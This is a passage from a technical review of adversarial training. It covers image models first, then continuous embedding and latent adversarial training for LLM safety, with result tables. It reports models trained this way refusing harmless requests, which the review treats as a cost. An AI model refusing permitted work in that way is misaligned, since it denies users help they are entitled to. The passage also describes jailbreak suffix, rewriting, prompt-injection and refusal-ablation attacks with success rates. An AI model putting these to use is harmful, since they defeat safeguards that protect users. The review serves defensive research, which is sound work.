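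At each ReLU layer during training, the method takes the part that the ReLU removed and passes it through the remaining affine maps, skipping their ReLUs, to get an output direction. It multiplies this direction by a random number between −1 and 1, adds it to the logits, and penalises any movement away from the network's current prediction. This takes extra forward computation and one ordinary backward pass for the weights.

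The formula is exact at z but not near it. Take z = (3, −4, −3). ReLU sets the last two entries to zero, so small changes to them have no effect. But the matrix I − vvᵀ removes only the component along (0, 4, 3) and leaves a change along (0, 3, −4) intact. The directions are therefore not those of the true Jacobian, and experiments would have to show whether they are useful.

On MNIST, Johnson and Rim found seven such directions per image in a small convolutional network. AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on 28.0% of images. When they removed each perturbation's component along the seven directions, the rate fell to 9.2%, but removing seven random directions left it at 25.4%. The control is not quite fair, because seven random directions out of 784 contain on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length, and the chosen seven may contain much more. Some of the drop could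 therefore come from making the perturbation smaller.

The budgets in the next table are L2 norms relative to the length of the image, and the figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Training | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.5% | 71.5% | 17.5% |
| Activation directions | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 88.5% | 60.3% |
| PGD-3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 92.8% | 72.5% |
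| PGD-40 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 76.0% |

The method matches PGD-3 up to a budget of 0.02. But at 0.02 the undefended network is still 98.6% accurate, and a defence can prevent only about 35 errors per 10,000 images. The larger budgets are more informative, and there the method gives real protection but clearly less than PGD-3. An epoch takes 12.7 seconds, slightly less than with PGD-3 and about a ninth of the time with PGD-40. Johnson and Rim chose their model from 25 random initialisations by its validation accuracy, and they make no claims beyond MNIST.

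*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) gives another gradient-free formula, for a graph network with its ReLUs removed. It shows that the perturbation that changes the output most moves every node along one direction set by the weights. Each node moves by an amount proportional to the square root of its number of connections, counting one to itself.

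The method of Johnson and Rim does not carry over directly to a transformer, because it needs affine maps that alternate with entrywise ReLUs. They were able to rewrite max-pooling in this form, since the larger of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), but attention has no such exact rewriting because it multiplies values by softmax weights that themselves depend on the input. Johnson and Rim suggest fixing the attention weights at their values for the clean input, as they do with the activation pattern, but they do not test this. Fixing the weights keeps the value term of the attention Jacobian and drops the key and query terms, which made up about a third of the response in the two-token example. The formula with I − vvᵀ also fails in feed-forward layers that use GELU, because the part of a vector that the activation keeps and the part that it removes are no longer orthogonal.

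## How is this used to train language models?

The methods described so far change an input slightly in any direction. This works for pixels, but text can change only by whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes. Adversarial training for text therefore usually perturbs the embeddings or later hidden states. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) point out in *MixAT* that most perturbed embeddings match no valid text, so only experiments can show whether training on them protects a model against prompts that people can type.

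### One normalised step, then several

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow brought the method to text in 2016. They took the gradient g of the loss with respect to all the word embeddings of a document together, and trained on the perturbation

δ = εg/‖g‖₂

This perturbation is the linearised maximiser when the whole text shares one L2 budget. A model could weaken such a perturbation by making its embeddings longer, so the embeddings were first rescaled to a fixed mean and variance. The model was a recurrent network, which reads words one after another, and the aim was better accuracy on ordinary text rather than resistance to attackers.

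Two methods from 2020 applied the idea to transformers such as BERT, again mainly to improve accuracy. FreeLB, by Zhu and colleagues, takes several projected gradient steps on the embeddings. It updates the weights with the average of the weight gradients from every step, so each backward pass is used for both the search and the training. SMART, by Jiang and colleagues, adds a smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is the largest difference, within the budget, between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed embeddings. The search for this difference can take one or more steps, but it cannot start at the clean input.

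### Why the smoothness penalty starts flat

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let D(δ) be the KL divergence between the output probabilities at x and at x + δ. D(δ) is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the gradient g there is zero. The linearised penalty is then zero for every perturbation, and the formula εg/‖g‖₂ divides zero by zero.

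The first term that tells perturbations apart is quadratic:

D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits and p is the vector of output probabilities. Curvature inside the network doesn't affect the divergence at this order, because the gradient of the divergence with respect to the logits is also zero at the clean input. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is ε times the leading eigenvector of JᵀFJ. This is a better choice than the leading singular vector of J, which may only add the same number to every logit. F maps such a shift to zero, so the shift doesn't change the divergence.

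Power iteration can find the eigenvector without explicit second derivatives. At a tiny random perturbation d, the gradient of D is approximately JᵀFJd, so computing that gradient performs one round of power iteration. For example, if JᵀFJ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and d has equal entries, the gradient points along (0.970, 0.243). A step in that direction achieves 96% of the largest possible quadratic term. With two classes the matrix has rank one, so one gradient gives the exact direction from almost any random start. The sign remains undetermined because the quadratic term is the same for δ and −δ.

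Miyato and colleagues used this approach in a second method, virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels because it compares the model's output on the perturbed input with its output on the clean input.

### Scoring a change of word

The linear approximation can also rank real edits. If a new word replaces the word at position i, the perturbation is the difference between their embeddings, and the predicted change in the loss is

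g\_i · (e\_new − e\_old)

where g\_i is the gradient at that position. One backward pass supplies g\_i for every position, and multiplying by the embedding table then scores every possible replacement. For 100 positions and 32,000 tokens, that is 3.2 million scores without another run of the model. If several words change at once, the linear formula simply adds their scores and ignores any interaction.

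Replacing a token moves its embedding a long way, which can make the linear approximation inaccurate. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart. The continuous methods below move each token by at most about 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding length, so such a replacement is 14 to 28 times as long. The remainder bound grows with the square of the distance, so it is 200 to 800 times as large, even if the curvature limit M stays the same. The score also favours long embeddings, for which the approximation is least reliable.

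The linear approximation can be badly wrong, as the two-token attention example shows. At (1, 0), the gradient with respect to x₂ is 0.072, so changing x₂ from 0 to 2 should raise the loss by 0.14, but it actually raises it by 1.00. Changing x₂ from 0 to −2 should lower the loss by 0.14, but it actually raises it by 0.13. A single slope cannot represent a loss that rises with a large change in either direction.

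Search methods for text therefore use the scores only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on those candidates. As a result, training on real text takes a lot of computation. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests followed by suffixes found in this way. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for one such example. Their own search in the embedding space takes 10 of each.

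### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues introduced two training methods, CAT and CAPO. Both start from harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one, which is always the same short refusal. CAT minimises

−½ log P(safe answer | x + δ) + ½ log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(normal answer | normal prompt)

The first term rewards refusal under attack, the second discourages the harmful answer, and the third preserves ordinary behaviour. Training uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Without further limits, the second term tended to dominate and models stopped answering harmless requests, so each of the first two terms has a cut-off below which it has almost no effect.

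The search chooses δ to make the harmful answer more likely. The training loss also depends on the safe answer, so the search does not exactly carry out the loss's inner maximisation. Xhonneux and colleagues leave a search against the safe answer, or separate searches for the two terms, to future work. Each token has its own L2 budget, but the updates use the sign of the gradient, which is the best linearised step for an L∞ budget. All the main experiments use ten steps.

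CAPO needs no ordinary examples. It compares the trained model at x + δ with the original model at the clean prompt x:

h = log [P(safe | x + δ) / P₀(safe | x)] − log [P(harmful | x + δ) / P₀(harmful | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where P₀ is the original model. At β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The odds of the safe answer over the harmful one, under attack, should then be e² ≈ 7.4 times the original odds without an attack. Exceeding the target also raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

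The budgets are fractions of the average embedding length. The budget was 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B. The figures for the two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-Mini, are inconsistent. The main text gives 0.1 for both, while the appendix lists 0.3 for CAT. For CAPO, the appendix lists 0.1 for Gemma 2B and 0.05 for Phi-3-Mini.

### Results on five models

The next table shows the share of 40 harmful requests on which each of three attacks succeeded, before and after training. One attack appends an optimised suffix, one evolves a prompt by genetic search, and one uses another language model to rewrite the request. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench scores the quality of conversations out of 10.

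| Model and training | Suffix | Genetic search | Rewriting | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5% | 12.5 → 5% | 27.5 → 15% | 38.9 → 38.3% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5% | 12.5 → 5% | 27.5 → 12.5% | 38.9 → 37.5% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5% | 12.5 → 2.5% | 40 → 40% | 69.4 → 67.3% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0% | 12.5 → 0% | 40 → 0% | 69.4 → 67.2% | 8.1 → 7.5 |
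| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5% | 65 → 0% | 90 → 77.5% | 54.3 → 50.7% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5% | 60 → 0% | 87.5 → 10% | 60.3 → 56.7% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5% | 10 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 43.2 → 43.0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

Robustness to embedding perturbations carries over to some real text. Training with the CAPO loss but no perturbations changed the success rate of suffix attacks by at most 2.5 points on both Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, so the gain comes from the perturbations. But CAT did little or nothing against rewritten requests on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. A rewritten request can differ from the original in most of its words, so it may lie far outside any small ball around the original embeddings.

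In training, CAPO also needed about 300 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, and CAT about 700 times fewer. Part of this reduction comes from smaller batches and fewer updates.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attack and the loss under suffix attack. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four models. When they removed the perturbation budget to check for gradient masking, the continuous attack broke every model. The gradients are therefore still usable, but the training offers no protection against someone who can set the embeddings freely.

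Adversarial training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this over-refusal because many of them do not use the chat format. One test used 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in training. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of them before adversarial training, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO. The R2D2 version of Zephyr answered 42.5%. When asked 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, Zephyr refused none before adversarial training, 217 after CAT and 308 after R2D2.

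### One step instead of ten

In a preliminary trial, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO using a single perturbation step equal in size to the perturbation budget. The success rate of suffix attacks fell by 62.5 percentage points with one step and 52.5 with ten, while the MMLU score fell by 2.5 points with one step and 1.4 with ten. The difference in attack success is four requests out of 40, so the trial shows that one step can work about as well as ten, but not that it works better.

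One linearised step often fails on images but seems to be enough here. One possible reason is that fine-tuning is short and changes the model only through small added matrices, which may leave less opportunity for catastrophic overfitting. But the trial did not run a multi-step attack on the one-step model's embeddings, the kind of test that reveals catastrophic overfitting in image models. The main versions of the continuous methods below also search with several steps.

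### Starting from a paraphrase

*MixAT* addresses the weakness against rewritten requests by replacing some harmful requests with persuasive paraphrases, then adding a continuous perturbation to the paraphrase's embeddings. This centres the perturbation ball on the paraphrase instead of the original request. Paraphrasing makes a larger change to the input than any gradient step could make reliably, and the gradient search then covers the small region around the paraphrase.

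Dékány and colleagues count a request as broken if at least one of a varied set of attacks succeeds, which is a stricter test than an average over attacks. For Zephyr 7B, the results were:

| Training | Requests broken by at least one attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56.2% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 56.1% |
| CAT, published model | 70.0% | 54.8% |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 56.4% |
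| Paraphrases and perturbations, in separate batches | 22.5% | 56.1% |
| *MixAT* | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| *MixAT* with suffix attacks | 7.5% | 55.9% |

Most of the benefit comes from training on both kinds of attack. Combining them in the same example adds 7.5 percentage points (three requests out of 40). Adding suffix attacks halves the remaining failures, but training then takes about eight times as much compute.

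The loss of usefulness varied by model. On safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, Zephyr's score fell from 98.8% to 74.0% with *MixAT* and to about 50% with CAT. Llama 3 8B's score on these prompts fell from 98.0% to 40.0% with *MixAT* and to 48.4% with CAT. Its MT-Bench score, on a scale of 100, fell from 73.3 to 55.6 with *MixAT* and to 65.7 with CAT.

These tests also show how much attack success depends on the evaluation. Under rewriting attacks, Xhonneux and colleagues report success rates of 10% for CAT on Zephyr and 60% for R2D2. Dékány and colleagues measured 42.5% for the published CAT model and 7.5% for R2D2, which reverses the ranking.

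### A theory based on learning from examples

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why perturbing embeddings should help against changes to the input. They study a transformer with linear attention that predicts a number from N examples in its prompt. A matrix W embeds each example. Training allows every embedding to move by up to ε in L2, while the test attack changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each. For a simplified training loss that upper-bounds the true adversarial loss, they prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

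(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ\_i⁴ / (σ\_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where the σ\_i are the singular values of W. With W fixed, a larger embedding budget ε makes this bound smaller.

The mechanism resembles ridge regression, which makes a linear model less sensitive by shrinking its coefficients. With one input feature of variance one, many examples and W = 1, the formula for the trained model multiplies the ordinary prediction by 1/(1 + ε²). A large budget therefore makes the model robust partly by making its predictions depend less on the examples, which would also reduce clean accuracy. W is trained too, so its singular values may change with ε. The theorem also assumes a continuous attack, so it doesn't account for text being discrete.

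The bound suggests avoiding very large or very small singular values in the embedding matrix. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT on the spread of these values, and call the result ER-CAT. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, with five attempts at each, and measured usefulness as the share of answers that a judge preferred to an older model's.

- **Vicuna 7B:** The preference rate was 65.1% with ER-CAT and 36.7% with CAT, but the success of rewriting attacks was also higher, at 16.0% compared with 7.8%.
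- **Llama 2 7B:** Suffix attacks succeeded in 15.6% of attempts instead of 23.6%, at almost the same preference rate.
- **Llama 3 8B:** The preference rate fell from 45.7% with CAT to 29.7%, with no consistent gain in robustness.

It is unclear whether the new penalty causes the improvements. ER-CAT gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, which could explain much of the gain in usefulness. Varying the penalty's strength fivefold also produced no clear trend. The baseline, CAT, cut Mistral's preference rate from 91.0% to 15.8%, a far larger loss than its MMLU score in the earlier experiments would suggest.

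### Giving harder examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the search for δ unchanged and alter how training combines the resulting losses. Their method, WARDEN, looks for the worst reweighting of the training examples whose KL divergence from equal weights is at most r. This adds a second maximisation around the first, and the second one has a convenient form. With L for the adversarial loss of one example, training minimises

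λr + (λ + κ) log [average of exp(L/(λ + κ))]

over the model's weights and over λ ≥ 0, where κ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)). If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 55% of the weight when λ + κ = 10 and 88% when λ + κ = 1. One version of WARDEN learns λ by gradient descent, and another solves for the best λ at every training step.

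The second version lowered the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral from 44.1% with CAPO to 20.6%, and the model remained about as useful. On Zephyr it lowered attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Some of that robustness therefore comes from refusing more requests of all kinds. Adding the first version to CAT had a similar effect on Llama 3 8B, where attack success fell from 6.3% to zero and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%.

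Gains were smaller where the original method was already strong. On Zephyr, average attack success fell from 1.25% for *MixAT* to zero. Controlling λ is essential, because holding it fixed at 5 gave 53.6% attack success on Mistral, worse than CAPO without reweighting. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that giving hard training examples more weight does not guarantee protection against different kinds of attack.

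### A negative result on prompt injection

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried using continuous perturbations to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the model processes, such as a web page or an e-mail. For their baseline, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on fixed examples of injected text with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another relative to a reference model. For the continuous version, they inserted ten extra embeddings into the injected text and adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection.

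| Position of the extra embeddings | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed text) | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

None of the six configurations beat the fixed text. Ten search steps gave better security than five at every position, but lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

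The test was poorly suited to showing an improvement because it uses fixed attacks, against which the baseline failed only 1.8% of the time. The same baseline failed 85% to 95% of the time under attacks that adapt to the model, but Chen and colleagues do not report adaptive tests of the continuous versions. Inserting new embeddings also differs from CAT, which perturbs every existing token within a budget.

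Training on real text did help against adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues used another language model to search for injections, with 240 attempts per example. Training on these injections with the same DPO loss lowered the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1% to 29.2%. Evaluating the reference model on the clean input instead of the injected one lowered it further to 12.3%. CAPO uses its reference model in the same way, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that training was unstable otherwise. Chen and colleagues' full run took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, so a continuous search that needs less compute would still be useful, but these experiments give no evidence that it can replace the search over text for prompt injection.

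### Perturbing hidden states

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, perturbs the hidden states at a chosen layer, usually with several gradient steps. The original version raises the ordinary training loss, while a later one by Sheshadri and colleagues pushes the model towards particular harmful answers. These perturbations are meant to imitate the effect of many different prompts, including ones that nobody has found yet. The choice of layer matters because the earlier damage budgets varied with depth and task.

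In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) used an L2 perturbation after the fourth of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B. Each search step still runs through about seven eighths of the network, so it takes only slightly less compute than a step on the embeddings.

Comparisons of latent training with embedding training have mixed results. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, at least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests to a published Llama 3 8B model with latent training, compared with 82.5% for CAT. When they retrained the model with the latent method themselves, the figure was 67.5%. On Zephyr, it was 97.5% for one latent-trained version and 52.5% for another, but the second version's MMLU score was 22.9%, no better than guessing among four answers.

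Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, avoid searching for a perturbation. For each training batch, they compute the difference between the average hidden states for sampled harmful and harmless requests, then remove the direction of this difference from the hidden states of the harmful requests.

Abbas and colleagues examined what latent training does to that direction. They computed it separately for three versions of Llama 2 7B, removed it from each version's hidden states, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each still refused. The version with embedding training refused 38.1%, the original model 20.4% and the version with latent training 16.9%. The confidence intervals of the last two overlap, so only embedding training showed a clear advantage.

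After latent training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. The researchers had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions, which would have made it harder to remove. Removing the direction found in the latent-trained model also did the most damage in the other two models. The experiment covers one model and an intervention that requires access to its internals, so it provides little evidence about robustness to prompts.
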